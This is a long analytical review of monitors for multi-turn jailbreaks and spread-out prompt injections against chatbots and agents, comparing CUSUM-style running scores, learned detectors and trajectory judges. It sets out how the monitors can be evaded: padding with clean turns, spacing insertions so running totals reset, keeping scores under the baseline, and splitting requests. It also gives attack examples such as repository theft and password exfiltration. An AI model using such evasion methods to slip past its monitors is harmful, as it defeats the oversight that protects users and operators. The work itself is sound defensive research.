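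SafeDream uses CUSUM's formula, but CUSUM's guarantees don't apply to it. The activations at each turn reflect the whole conversation up to that point, so a suspicious first message can raise the risk at every later turn, and the running score counts the same evidence each time. SafeDream subtracts the benign average from the risk network's output. To get a log-likelihood ratio from a well-calibrated network, it would have to subtract the log-odds of the network's base rate instead. The simulated continuations also add alarms that CUSUM theory doesn't cover.

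The only remaining evidence on false alarms is the measured rate of 7.9%, which applies to conversations of about five turns. If false alarms continued at the same rate per turn, about 56% of benign 50-turn conversations would trigger at least one.

### Rules that reward persistence

Corll's *Peak + Accumulation* takes CUSUM only as an analogy. Its formula is meant for proxies, programs that sit between an application and a language model and have to approve or block requests in well under a millisecond. The monitor searches each turn for suspicious phrases in several categories, each with its own weight. Telling the model that it is now in developer mode counts as role confusion, for example, and scores 0.5, while a claim that an administrator has approved the request scores 0.3. The conversation's score is

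highest turn score + 0.45 × (share of turns with a match) + 0.15 × (number of categories matched − 1) + bonuses,

capped at 1, and the proxy blocks the request at 0.7. One bonus adds 0.2 when the scores rise over three turns in a row. The other adds 0.7 when the user keeps sending nearly the same message, which is meant to catch attackers who simply retry.

Corll started from a flaw in averaging. If every turn of a conversation scores 0.5, any weighted average is also 0.5, no matter how long the attack goes on. For four such turns, the new formula gives 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, which is high enough to block the conversation. If only one of the four turns matches, the score is about 0.61 and the conversation continues.

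The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and raised false alarms on 1.20% of 10,066 benign conversations, almost all of which came from real ChatGPT users. Corll set the formula's parameters on separate data. A false-alarm rate this low on real conversations is a useful result, but many operators would need a lower one. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, only about 7% of alarms would be real.

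The attacks were easy to detect. Corll extracted suspicious sentences from a collection of single-turn jailbreaks, sorted them into four categories that the detector also uses, and assembled them into conversations. Most attacks therefore contain several conspicuous turns, and the formula only has to add up obvious evidence. The detection rate is also sensitive to small changes in the formula. Raising the persistence weight from 0.375 to 0.400 lifted it from 77.4% to 89.8%, because a group of similar attacks crossed the threshold at once. Corll's results also leave out the two collections of innocuously worded attacks that the phrase search missed entirely, and do not report detection delay.

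Because the formula uses a share instead of a sum, an attacker can also lower the score by opening with clean turns. Eight role-confusion turns after twelve clean ones give a score of 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.68, just under the threshold, unless a bonus applies. The twelve clean turns would not affect a CUSUM score. In Corll's data, 15 of the 54 missed attacks got through because benign opening turns diluted the score.

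The results also depend on which conversations are labeled benign. Corll's benign set included 60 conversations with one injected turn among three or four clean ones, and the formula did not flag them, which was correct under that label. That is sensible for a chatbot whose users sometimes write odd things, but an operator whose agent reads strangers' web pages may want an alarm for a single injection.

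THRD, a defense for chatbots by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, gives persistence a different form. At each turn, a prompted language model rates the user's message from 1 to 5. Another check reads the conversation history for signs of escalation, and a third asks whether the chatbot's last reply could help with something harmful. The risk at turn *i* is

F<sub>i</sub> = R<sub>i</sub> + (1 − (R<sub>i</sub> − 1)/4) × √(αH² + βE²),

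where R<sub>i</sub> is the rating of the current message. H and E are the verdicts of the history check and the reply check from the previous turn, and each is zero if that check found nothing. An innocuous message with a rating of 1 gets the full weight of the history. A message with a rating of 5 gets none, since it is alarming enough by itself. THRD adds a penalty if the score hasn't fallen over the last three turns. Despite the running notation, no evidence accumulates in F<sub>i</sub> as it does in CUSUM. Most of the memory is in the history check, which works like a whole-trajectory judge.

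Ma and colleagues ran live attacks against the defended chatbot instead of replaying recorded conversations, so the attacker could react to its refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defense reduced the success rate of X-Teaming on one set of harmful requests from 100% to 4.0%. Two defenses designed for single messages, applied separately at each turn, reduced it only to 63.5% and 86.2%.

Some of this success may come from a lockout, because THRD refuses everything after its first refusal in a conversation. X-Teaming depends heavily on repeated tries, which the lockout prevents. The lockout also makes a false alarm more harmful, since one mistake ends the conversation. Ma and colleagues measured needless refusals with harmless single prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The refusal rate on Qwen rose from 9.6% to 12.4%, but this test doesn't measure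 how often a long, innocent conversation would trigger the lockout. THRD first detected over 70% of the attacks at the second turn or later, so up to 30% were conspicuous from the first message.

### Drift, disclosures and softening refusals

Mishra and colleagues try to find warning signs that don't depend on suspicious wording. Their monitor tracks three:

- *Drift* measures how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic. It is 1 minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the opening and the current state.
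- *Disclosure* measures how much the chatbot has revealed about each person, organization or place. Sensitive details count for more, and the measure rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- *Softening* is the downward slope of the chatbot's refusals over the last few turns.

The simplest version of the monitor rescales these signals and adds them with weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. A learned version, CRA-Net, feeds them and five other features, such as the length of each reply, into a small recurrent network that updates a risk estimate at every turn. Both versions raise an alarm when the highest estimate so far reaches a threshold, so neither is a form of CUSUM.

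Mishra and colleagues built their own collection of 1,200 conversations, each with exactly eight user turns, to avoid the flaw they found in CoSafe. Half are attacks that split a forbidden request into fragments, wear down the chatbot's refusals or piece together a private profile. The other half are benign conversations on similar topics. They made a second version in which GPT-4o-mini reworded the templates. For each detector, they set the threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a validation sample, then counted false alarms in a separate test sample.

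| Detector | AUC, original | AUC, reworded | False alarms, original | False alarms, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest drift | 0.553 | 0.616 | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| Weighted sum of three signals | 0.598 | 0.569 | 66.7% | 72.5% |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.8% | 42.5% |
| CRA-Net, adversarial training | 0.919 | 0.919 | 29.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the transcript | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% | 0% |

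The weighted sum did badly mainly because, in the private-profile conversations, it tended to score the benign ones higher than the attacks. The benign conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie, whose biographies are full of recognizable names and places, while the attacks were about invented people. The disclosure signal therefore rose more in the benign conversations.

CRA-Net's nearly perfect result depended on the wording. When the templates changed, its false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. Adversarial training, which discourages the network from encoding the type of attack, made its ranking stable across wordings but less accurate on the original one. Neither version reliably detected new types of attack. When tested on a type left out of its training, CRA-Net scored an AUC of 0.447 on fragments and 0.000 on private profiles, where it ranked every benign conversation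 above every attack. It recognized worn-down refusals perfectly, probably because the softening signal tracks exactly that.

The delay figures are hard to interpret because Mishra and colleagues define time to detection as the number of turns left before the attack begins, but describe CRA-Net's average of 1.83 turns as the time left before the conversation ends. The second reading makes more sense. It would put the average alarm at about the sixth of eight turns, which leaves little time to intervene, since the attacker may ask for the harmful result in the last turn. The researchers also describe three ways to rewrite the attacks to evade detection, such as inserting benign turns between the fragments, but give no results for them.

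False alarms on real conversations depended heavily on the threshold. After the researchers expanded the collection to five types of attack, a threshold of 0.476 caught 90% of attacks, but the adversarially trained network also flagged all 1,000 benign conversations in a sample from ShareGPT, a public archive of ChatGPT chats. At 0.492, the network flagged none of them and reportedly caught every attack in the test.

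Mishra and colleagues recommend the higher setting, but it looks fragile. The entire benign sample scored within a band 0.016 wide, so a slight change in traffic could take the monitor from no false alarms to constant ones. They also chose the threshold on the same 1,000 conversations they used to measure its false-alarm rate. The reported detection rates are also doubtful, because a higher threshold can't catch more attacks than a lower one on the same data.

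A further test used 750 human-written attacks from CoSafe and 222 benign ShareGPT conversations. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic data, reached an AUC of 0.919. But at its originally calibrated threshold, it caught only 20.7% of the attacks, with false alarms on 1.8% of the benign conversations. A monitor can usually rank unfamiliar attacks above benign conversations and still miss most of the attacks if its threshold doesn't suit the new data.

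The same question about familiar patterns applies to agents that use tools. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* borrows methods that banks use against card fraud. Before an agent acts, a set of decision trees computes a risk score from 42 features of the run so far, such as the share of recent steps that used a high-risk tool and whether an email recipient is new. Depending on the score, the system allows the action, asks for confirmation or blocks it.

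These attacks are more spread out than most of the jailbreaks, since the harm is in the order of the actions. But all 12,000 interactions came from templates, and the features match the templates closely. Three of the four attack patterns consist of reading something sensitive and then sending a message outside, and one feature measures the number of turns between those two events. The fourth is a steady climb toward riskier tools, which another feature measures. Unsurprisingly, the group containing both features did nearly as well alone as the full detector. A more demanding test would include many employees who read a confidential file and email it to a client for good reasons.

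### Alarms with a stated error rate

The false-alarm rates of the monitors above were all measured in tests. E-valuator, a monitor by Sadhuka and colleagues, instead lets the operator choose a rate and then sets the alarm to stay within it. It looks for wrong answers rather than attacks, but its method applies to any sequence of scores and avoids SafeDream's problem of counting old evidence repeatedly.

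E-valuator estimates the likelihood ratio with ordinary classifiers. For each step *t*, the researchers train a logistic regression that reads all the scores up to that step and estimates g<sub>t</sub>, the chance that the run will succeed. If π is the share of all runs that succeed, the evidence for failure is

M<sub>t</sub> = [(1 − g<sub>t</sub>) / g<sub>t</sub>] × [π / (1 − π)].

The second factor removes the effect of the base rate. Suppose 80% of runs succeed and, after four steps, the classifier gives the current run a 50% chance of success. The odds of failure were 1 to 4 at the start and are now 1 to 1, so the scores are four times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. Each M<sub>t</sub> covers the whole sequence so far, so the monitor doesn't multiply it by earlier values.

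Because these estimates contain errors, E-valuator calibrates its threshold on successful runs held out from training. The resulting limit on false alarms holds with high probability for any scoring function and any estimate of the ratio, as long as future successful runs resemble the held-out ones. A poor estimate makes the monitor miss more failures.

In the experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed within the target on all six datasets. On HotpotQA, with a 40% target, a calibrated threshold on the raw scores caught only 36% of failing runs, less than half as many as E-valuator. This comparison overstates the value of the likelihood ratio, because the raw-score threshold raised false alarms on only 12% of successful runs, compared with 31% for E-valuator. On a set of mathematics problems with a 30% target, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods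 took at least 6.8. False-alarm targets of 30% or 40% may suit an operator who abandons bad runs early to save computing costs, but they are far too high for a security monitor that interrupts people's work.

Schirmer and colleagues asked whether the likelihood ratio is needed at all. Their monitor raises an alarm as soon as a single safety score falls below a threshold λ. In the simpler of two versions, they choose the highest λ for which

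(n × observed false-alarm rate + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe calibration sequences and ε is the target. This keeps the false-alarm rate within ε on average over possible calibration samples. For a target of 1%, it takes at least 99 safe sequences, far fewer than the 765 that E-valuator needs for its stronger guarantee.

Schirmer and colleagues compared these thresholds with two versions of E-valuator on mathematics problems, single harmful requests and red-team conversations, in which people had tried to get harmful answers from a chatbot. The calibrated methods stayed within their targets. The version of E-valuator that uses the theoretical threshold of 1/α exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on mathematics answers from one model, as Sadhuka and colleagues' own results would suggest. In the red-team conversations, E-valuator's calibrated version caught the most harmful cases,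 but no method caught more than 80% of them. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the underlying scores, which came from Llama Guard, a classifier that had not been trained for this task. Detection was close to 100% on the single requests, where the classifier had been trained on similar data.

Sadhuka and colleagues found that E-valuator stops failing runs earlier than a simple threshold does, but Schirmer and colleagues found that it raises alarms later. They may disagree partly because of how they measure delay. Schirmer and colleagues average the alarm's position over only the bad sequences a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches five bad runs, each 40% of the way through, and another catches the same five at the same points plus three harder ones at 90%. The second monitor is better, but its average delay is 59% instead of 40%. A fair comparison would use the same set of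 runs for both monitors, including the ones they miss.

A simple threshold can compete with a running score here because each score already reflects everything up to that point. The result doesn't show that a threshold would work as well on a classifier that scores one product page at a time. Neither group tested manipulation that an attacker had deliberately spread out. One dataset contains honest mistakes, and the red-team conversations may include blunt requests as well as gradual ones.

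Schirmer and colleagues can also set the threshold to limit missed detections instead of false alarms, but for security this guarantee is much weaker. The limit on false alarms depends only on benign runs, so it still holds if attackers change tactics, whereas the limit on misses requires future attacks to resemble those in the calibration data. An attacker who knows this has an incentive to make them different.

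## An experiment on what accumulation adds

The monitors in the replay tests differed in their classifiers, training data and thresholds as well as in how they combined scores, so those tests can't show how much accumulation contributed. Corll's *Amplify, Don't Create*, the source of the repository-theft example, describes an experiment designed to isolate that contribution. The experiment applies one fixed per-step detector to attacks spread over several steps of an agent's run and compares two ways of summarizing the scores.

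The *peak* is the highest score in the run. *Persistence* is the highest value of the CUSUM total during the run, with the median score of benign steps as the baseline. A per-step classifier raises an alarm on a run exactly when the peak reaches the classifier's threshold, so peak represents step-by-step detection. The results therefore support accumulation only if persistence outperforms peak.

### Hidden attacks and harmless twins

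The detector combines two classifiers and uses the higher of their scores. One looks for short character sequences that are typical of injections, and the other compares the meaning of the text with a bank of known attacks. Corll set the alarm threshold at 0.50 before generating any spread-out attacks and didn't retrain or adjust the detector afterwards.

If the attack generator could query this detector, it could rewrite its text until the detector missed it. The generator therefore received scores only from a different judge, the language model Qwen3-30B, and had up to six rounds to bring each piece of text below the threshold. The fixed detector scored the text afterwards. Another language model checked that each piece still contained a concrete instruction tied to an action in the run, such as pushing code to a remote repository. Without that check, a piece might score low only because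 it contained no instruction.

Corll inserted the attack text into clean recorded runs from the benchmark in *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), in which agents shop, manage GitHub repositories and run everyday errands. Corll also made the same number of harmless insertions in other clean runs. These fit the context but contained no instruction to redirect the agent.

Controls like these guard against accidental cues such as the turn counts in CoSafe. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) used only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts, and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on a standard test. Detectors trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the same moments with the injection removed, and 98% of harmless notices in the same format.

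Corll's main measure is how much each run's persistence or peak increases from before the insertions to after them. The baseline matters because the repository runs with room for four insertions were unusual. Before any insertions, persistence already separated the runs chosen for attacks from the controls with an AUC of 0.750. Afterwards, the AUC was 0.792 among the runs that remained in the study. Reporting only the second number would have credited the monitor with differences that existed before the attack.

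### Attacks with a conspicuous step

Corll first tested the detector on nine concentrated attacks, in which a single step tends to stand out, and 40 benign runs. The AUC for single steps was 0.766. For whole runs, it was 0.828 with peak and 0.858 with persistence. Persistence's AUC was 0.092 higher than the single-step AUC, with a 95% interval of 0.025 to 0.155. It was 0.031 higher than peak's, with an interval of −0.033 to 0.100, so the difference between persistence and peak was not statistically significant.

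The 0.092 is a poor measure of what accumulation adds. Peak, which accumulates nothing, accounts for 0.062 of it. The attack runs were also longer. They contained all 33 attack steps, an average of at least 3.7 per run, while the benign runs averaged at most 2.1 steps. If six scores are drawn at random from the same distribution, the highest of four beats the highest of the other two in two-thirds of cases. Scoring whole runs instead of single steps can therefore raise the AUC without better evidence of an attack. CUSUM also has very little to add up in runs this short.

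### Repository theft in four pieces

The main test spread an instruction to steal a code repository over four insertions per run. Corll began with six attacked runs and excluded two. In one, an insertion scored 0.523 under the fixed detector, so the attack no longer counted as spread out. The other failed the check for concrete instructions. Corll compared the remaining four, drawn from three tasks, with six runs containing harmless insertions.

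| | Added persistence | Added peak |
|---|---|---|
| Four attacks | 0.0082, 0.0329, 0.0513, 0.1432 | 0, 0, 0.0113, 0.0513 |
| Six controls | Median 0.0150, two highest 0.0545 and 0.0597 | 0, 0, 0.0120, 0.0153, 0.0207, 0.0484 |
| AUC | 0.708 | 0.417 |

An AUC of 0.708 means the attack added more persistence than the control in 17 of the 24 possible pairs. Peak did slightly worse than guessing. Corll concludes that mild suspicion accumulated over the four insertions, since a single high-scoring insertion would have raised the peak too.

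The data only weakly support this conclusion. The two highest controls added more persistence than three of the four attacks. Without the attack that added 0.1432, the AUC would fall to 0.61. The value 0.0513 appears in both columns, and the order of Corll's lists suggests that both entries belong to the same run. If so, persistence in that run rose exactly as much as peak, as it would if one high-scoring insertion caused the whole rise. That would leave only one run with an accumulated rise larger than any the harmless insertions produced. Even if all ten runs were independent, chance would produce an AUC of 0.708 or more about 18% of the time.

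### What four insertions can add

The small values follow from how CUSUM works. Suppose the baseline is 0.43 and the per-step threshold is 0.50, close to the settings in the experiment. An insertion that scores 0.48 is 0.05 above the baseline, so four of them add at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Insertions that score 0.41 are below the baseline and add nothing, however many there are.

The attack reaches the full 0.20 only if no step between the insertions lowers the total. A benign step that scores 0.40 subtracts 0.03, so a total that starts at zero depends on how many such steps separate the insertions.

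| Benign steps between insertions | Total after each of the four insertions |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 |
| One | 0.05, 0.07, 0.09, 0.11 |
| Two | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |

With two benign steps in each gap, the total falls back to zero before the next insertion, and four insertions produce no more persistence than one. The GitHub tasks in AgentDyn average 6.3 steps, so the insertions in them can't be far apart. An attacker with a 60-step run could leave more than a dozen steps between insertions.

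Because the baseline is the median score of benign steps, about half of those steps raise the total, which makes false alarms more likely. An operator could prevent some false alarms by raising the baseline to 0.46, but an insertion scoring 0.48 would then add only 0.02 to the total instead of 0.05.

CUSUM is therefore useful only for scores between the baseline and the threshold, a range about 0.07 wide in this example. Two earlier runs by Corll are consistent with this. When the insertions scored between 0.47 and 0.49, persistence reached an AUC of 0.75. In a run that aimed for scores between 0.41 and 0.46, with a baseline of 0.451, its AUC was 0.463, about the same as guessing. These figures don't subtract what was there before insertion, so differences between the original runs may have affected them.

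For the four-insertion attacks, Corll aimed for scores between 0.46 and 0.50, high enough for accumulation to help detection. A real attacker would have good reason to aim for lower scores.

### When the detector sees no difference

Corll then repeated the procedure with file and download actions and with shopping tasks. Added persistence separated attacks from controls with an AUC of 0.167, which means that the harmless insertions usually added more persistence than the attacks did.

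| | Repository theft | Broader actions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.4295 | 0.4285 |
| Median score of attack insertions | 0.434 | 0.410 |
| Share scoring between 0.46 and 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| Median persistence added by attacks | 0.0421 | 0 |
| Median persistence added by controls | 0.0150 | 0.0235 |
| Attacked runs remaining | 4 | 3 |

In the repository runs, the median margin over the baseline was less than 0.005, and most of the signal came from a minority of higher-scoring insertions. In the broader runs, the median margin was negative. The detector gave almost every action, harmful or not, a score near 0.42, and it rated some routine GitHub reads higher than instructions to download an attacker's file.

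Three more attacks in the broader test failed the check for concrete instructions, and all three added more persistence than the attacks that passed. In this small sample, the detector reacted more strongly to text without a usable instruction than to text with one.

Corll tried baselines from 0.25 to 0.50, and the attack insertions did not add more than the controls at any of them. At 0.25, total persistence did separate the two groups of runs, with an AUC of 0.889, but nearly every step exceeds a baseline that low, so the total mainly reflected the length of the run. The broader test comes close to the case in which attacks and benign steps have the same distribution of scores and no running score can help.

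Corll sets no alarm threshold for persistence and reports no false-alarm rate per trajectory or detection delay, so the study doesn't show how an alarm based on persistence would perform. An AUC of 0.708 could come with a false-alarm rate that no operator would accept. Corll also doesn't report whether an agent that read the insertions would have obeyed them. All the results come from one detector, so the contrast between repository theft and the broader actions may be due more to that detector than to the two kinds of attack.

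### Twelve runs of three tasks

Corll rejects running more models on the same tasks as a remedy for this small sample. Four models on three tasks would produce 12 attacked runs, but those runs would share the structure of three tasks, including where the agent uses git and how suspicious its ordinary steps look.

Statisticians use the term pseudoreplication for the error of treating related observations as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. The same error can occur in language model evaluations when a test has several questions about the same passage. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that if the answers to such a group of questions are perfectly correlated, the whole group counts as one observation.

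Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive what repeated runs contribute. If the true result varies between tasks with variance τ², and single runs of the same task vary with variance σ², then the average over M tasks with N runs each has variance

(τ² + σ²/N) / M.

More runs per task shrink only the second term. Even with unlimited runs, three tasks leave a variance of τ²/3.

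*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the intraclass correlation r, which is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. The same formula implies that MN runs are equivalent to MN / (1 + (N − 1)r) independent runs. Corll's 12 runs would be equivalent to 4.8 independent runs if r is 0.5, and to 3.2 if r is 0.9.

High values of r are plausible. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of one coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time, so only 35 tasks had mixed results. Different models would probably vary more than repeated runs of one model, but they would still work with the same three repositories.

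Combining tasks with attacks can inflate a sample in a similar way. AgentDyn has 560 attack cases, but Li and colleagues produced them by pairing 60 user tasks with 28 attack goals, so each task appears in nine or ten cases. Researchers can account for this repetition in their analysis. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues ran one benchmark 3,240 times per model but calculated uncertainty from its 36 attack tools. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) averages the results within each task, then bases its confidence interval on the number of tasks. A 95% interval calculated this way extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction with three tasks, compared with about 2 with many tasks.

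Corll's three tasks can't give strong evidence even in the best case. If a test compares the three task averages with the six controls by rank, the lowest p-value it can produce is 1/84, or 0.0119. This is because there are 84 ways to choose which three of the nine values belong to the attacks, all equally likely if the attacks have no effect, and the attacks take the top three places in only one of them. The p-value exceeds 0.05 if the control ranks above the attack in more than two of the 18 attack-control pairs.

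Corll projected that a larger run on the same tasks would reach an AUC of about 0.78, even on optimistic assumptions. That AUC corresponds to four pairs in the wrong order and a p-value of 0.13. The calculation also treats the six controls as independent, which they may not be.

### What a stronger detector might change

The detector's weakness on file downloads is understandable. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) describes the same type of character-based classifier, trained to recognize attempts to override instructions, reassign the model's role or extract hidden text. An instruction to save a file in a certain folder contains no wording typical of such attempts. The classifier caught 96% of the injections in Corll's test, but Corll lists attacks that depend on context or contain few telltale words among its remaining weaknesses.

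A stronger detector would increase the margin on each step, which helps accumulation. It would also push some insertions over the per-step threshold, so catching them would no longer require accumulation. Corll saw the second effect on the concentrated attacks. Replacing one of the detector's two classifiers raised the per-step AUC from 0.677 to 0.766, and the trajectory scores' lead over it shrank from 0.137 to 0.092.

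A detector with access to the agent's internal activations may find margins that the text alone doesn't reveal. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each new message or tool result moves the model's internal state in a direction associated with unsafe behavior, then adds up the movements. The paper tests this method on six models with a benchmark that hides harmful instructions in otherwise benign runs.

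The plain sum did poorly, with AUCs between 0.57 and 0.71, because ordinary steps also moved the state in that direction and their contributions accumulated. The researchers then adjusted the direction so that the average benign step contributed zero, and removed the main ways benign steps vary. The AUCs rose to between 0.90 and 0.98. The monitor caught 60% to 85% of the attacks, with no false alarms on the benign test runs.

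This is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence for accumulation. Adding up the movements cancels the intermediate states, so the sum equals the difference between the model's current state and its starting state. The current state already combines information from the earlier steps, because the model has processed them. The method may therefore work because its score reflects context, as with the monitors for which a simple threshold was enough. It also requires access to the model's activations, and the attackers in these tests weren't trying to evade it.

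### What would make a replication decisive

The experiment would first need more tasks. By a standard approximation for rank tests, it would take about 24 independent attack tasks and 24 independent control tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.708 at the one-sided 5% level. Corll found four suitable repository tasks in AgentDyn, and only three of them had enough git actions for four insertions. Other sources recorded git commands as free-form shell text, which made it hard to tie an instruction to a specific action. Corll proposes writing new tasks or building a program that extracts git actions from real recordings.

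*MetaPI*, a newer tool from Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), could supply part of what is missing. It converts existing tests of agents' usefulness into injection tests, and they have applied it to personal assistants, customer service and terminal work. It runs each attack in the original environment, so researchers can see whether the agent obeys. They would still have to divide the attacks into pieces, and the terminal tasks may have the same problem with shell text.

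*MetaPI* also suggests better controls, because it distinguishes what the owner of a text is entitled to say from what exceeds their authority. A job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not tell the agent to hire them. A repository test could compare an attacker's request to copy the code with a team leader's genuine request to back it up. Corll's harmless insertions contain no competing instruction, so they don't test whether a monitor would mistake a legitimate request for an attack. This is a real risk with existing detectors. When Li and colleagues added the ProtectAI filter to a GPT-4o agent in AgentDyn, where every task includes helpful instructions from third parties, the share of tasks the agent completed when not under attack fell from 53% to zero.

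The researchers should make two copies of each recorded run and insert the attack in one and the harmless request in the other, so that differences between runs cancel. They should then use separate benign runs to set thresholds for peak and persistence that give the same false-alarm rate per trajectory, and count how many attacks each measure catches. This requires many benign runs, because even 300 independent ones without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

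Finally, the test needs several detectors and an attacker who can query them. Corll's generator had no access to the detector's scores, yet many of its insertions scored at or below the baseline. An attacker with access could aim for that range, and the replication would then show whether an instruction that scores too low to add anything to CUSUM can still get the agent to copy the repository.

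## Language models that judge the whole trajectory

A whole-trajectory judge reads the full record of an agent's run along with a question, such as whether the agent took any unsafe action. It can therefore consider an instruction that scores below CUSUM's baseline and so adds nothing to the running score. For example, it can use a remark at step 3 to interpret a tool call at step 40, if it connects the two.

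### What separate scores lose

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a supplier into account A, and the agent later pays into account B. In another run, the user names account B and the agent pays into B. A per-step classifier gives both account numbers the same low score because neither is suspicious on its own, so no running score built from those scores can separate the two runs. A judge that reads both steps can separate them by comparing the account the user named with the account the agent paid.

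*AgentDoG* (2026) presents a family of small judge models from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to send 200 yuan to Zhang Wei. A contact search returns three people with that name, but the agent assumes the user means a coworker and sends the money. The request, the search and the payment each look ordinary, and the payment is a mistake only because the search left the recipient unclear.

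Whether a judge makes such a comparison depends a lot on what it is asked. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge told to check each step flagged every fault of four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and it flagged none of 100 clean runs. When the same judge read every step but was told to assess only the reply, the gap between its flag rates on faulty and clean runs fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

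Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, found a similar effect with monitors for a service that sometimes leaks one customer's data to another. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. Nine models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy, the mean of the share of leaks caught and the share of clean replies passed. Guessing gets 50%, and a 20-line program got 100%. Adding one sentence that told the monitor to check whether the value suited the field raised the average of seven of the models from 58.9% to 83.8%. A shopping agent's operator could similarly tell the judge to compare each order with the user's instructions, but nobody can list every important comparison in advance.

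A judge also can't use evidence that isn't in the record. Let P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> be the distributions of whole records in benign and attacked runs. Xu shows that the balanced accuracy of any monitor that reads one record is at most

½ + ½ TV(P<sub>0</sub>, P<sub>1</sub>),

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of records. If the two distributions are the same, TV is 0 and the best judge can only guess, just like a running score when the scores match. But the full text usually contains more evidence than the scores do.

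### Rereading the requests so far

In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look harmless, as in AgentLAB's tool chaining. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents DecomposedHarm, a dataset of 4,634 such tasks, including agent tasks, image generation and question answering. These attacks succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o.

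The researchers call guarding against these attacks "surprisingly easy". Their monitor is a small, cheap language model that rereads all the requests so far whenever a new one arrives. With a carefully written prompt, it defended successfully in 93% of cases, more than Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, and it cut costs by 90% and latency by half.

The 93% has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, which Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) provide from a separate test in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign agent tasks from DecomposedHarm and had the language model Gemma 4 play the agent and simulate its tools. They then set each monitor's threshold so that at most 10% of benign records triggered an alarm at any point. One of Chen and colleagues' prompts, also running on Gemma 4, detected 94.4% of the harmful records. The original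 result therefore looks credible, but with false alarms on up to one in ten benign records.

Chen and colleagues also tested their monitor with automated red-teaming and with attacks mixed into large numbers of random tasks, and they report that it remained robust. This is an advantage over CUSUM, whose total falls during clean steps, because a judge can still read the earlier requests. But random filler is a fairly mild test, since an attacker could choose filler that gives the harmful requests an innocent explanation, such as a few messages about a planned security exercise.

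Pramod and colleagues' comparison of monitors also shows how much the earlier record helps. All results below come from Gemma 4, and detection rates are measured at a false-alarm rate of at most 10% per trajectory.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split requests caught | Injections caught | AUC on injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 81.5% | 0.921 |
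| The whole record so far | The combined intent of the tasks | 95.6% | No usable threshold | 0.521 |
| The whole record so far | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 99.7% | 0.985 |
| Quotes that a first model extracts from the record | The quotes | 93.2% | 99.5% | 0.990 |

The first and third monitors both judge the agent's current action and differ mainly in how much they read, so comparing them is a cleaner test than most tests of running scores. Access to the earlier record reduced the share of missed decomposition attacks from 21.6% to 5.7%. The first monitor still caught nearly four-fifths of the attacks by reading single messages, so most of the attacks contained at least one conspicuous action, as many of AgentLAB's did.

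The monitor that judged combined intent did no better than guessing on injections. In that part of the benchmark, the benign records contain the same injected text as the harmful ones, but the agent ignores it, so a monitor that reacts to suspicious content raises an alarm in both cases. Some operators would want to hear about every attempted injection and would count the alarms on benign records as correct, but Pramod and colleagues want an alarm only when the agent does something harmful.

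### One verdict at the end or one at every step

A judge that gives a single verdict at the end of a run reads the record once and has all the evidence, which often includes the harm already done. But as *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) points out, that verdict arrives after the agent has acted, for example by sending an email. A judge that gives a new verdict before each action can still stop a harmful one.

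Giving a fresh verdict at every step requires the judge to read much more than giving one verdict at the end. In a run of 100 steps with 500 tokens each, a single final verdict requires reading 50,000 tokens. Rereading the growing record at every step requires 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 2.5 million tokens, although software that stores processed text can avoid much of the repeated work. Each verdict is also another chance for a false alarm. JDPI raised twice as many false alarms when it checked at every turn as when it checked once.

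Pramod and colleagues measure whether an alarm comes at a useful time. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their records, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, then collects passwords and mails them to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would interrupt a user who had not yet done anything harmful, and one at message 71 would be too late to protect the passwords.

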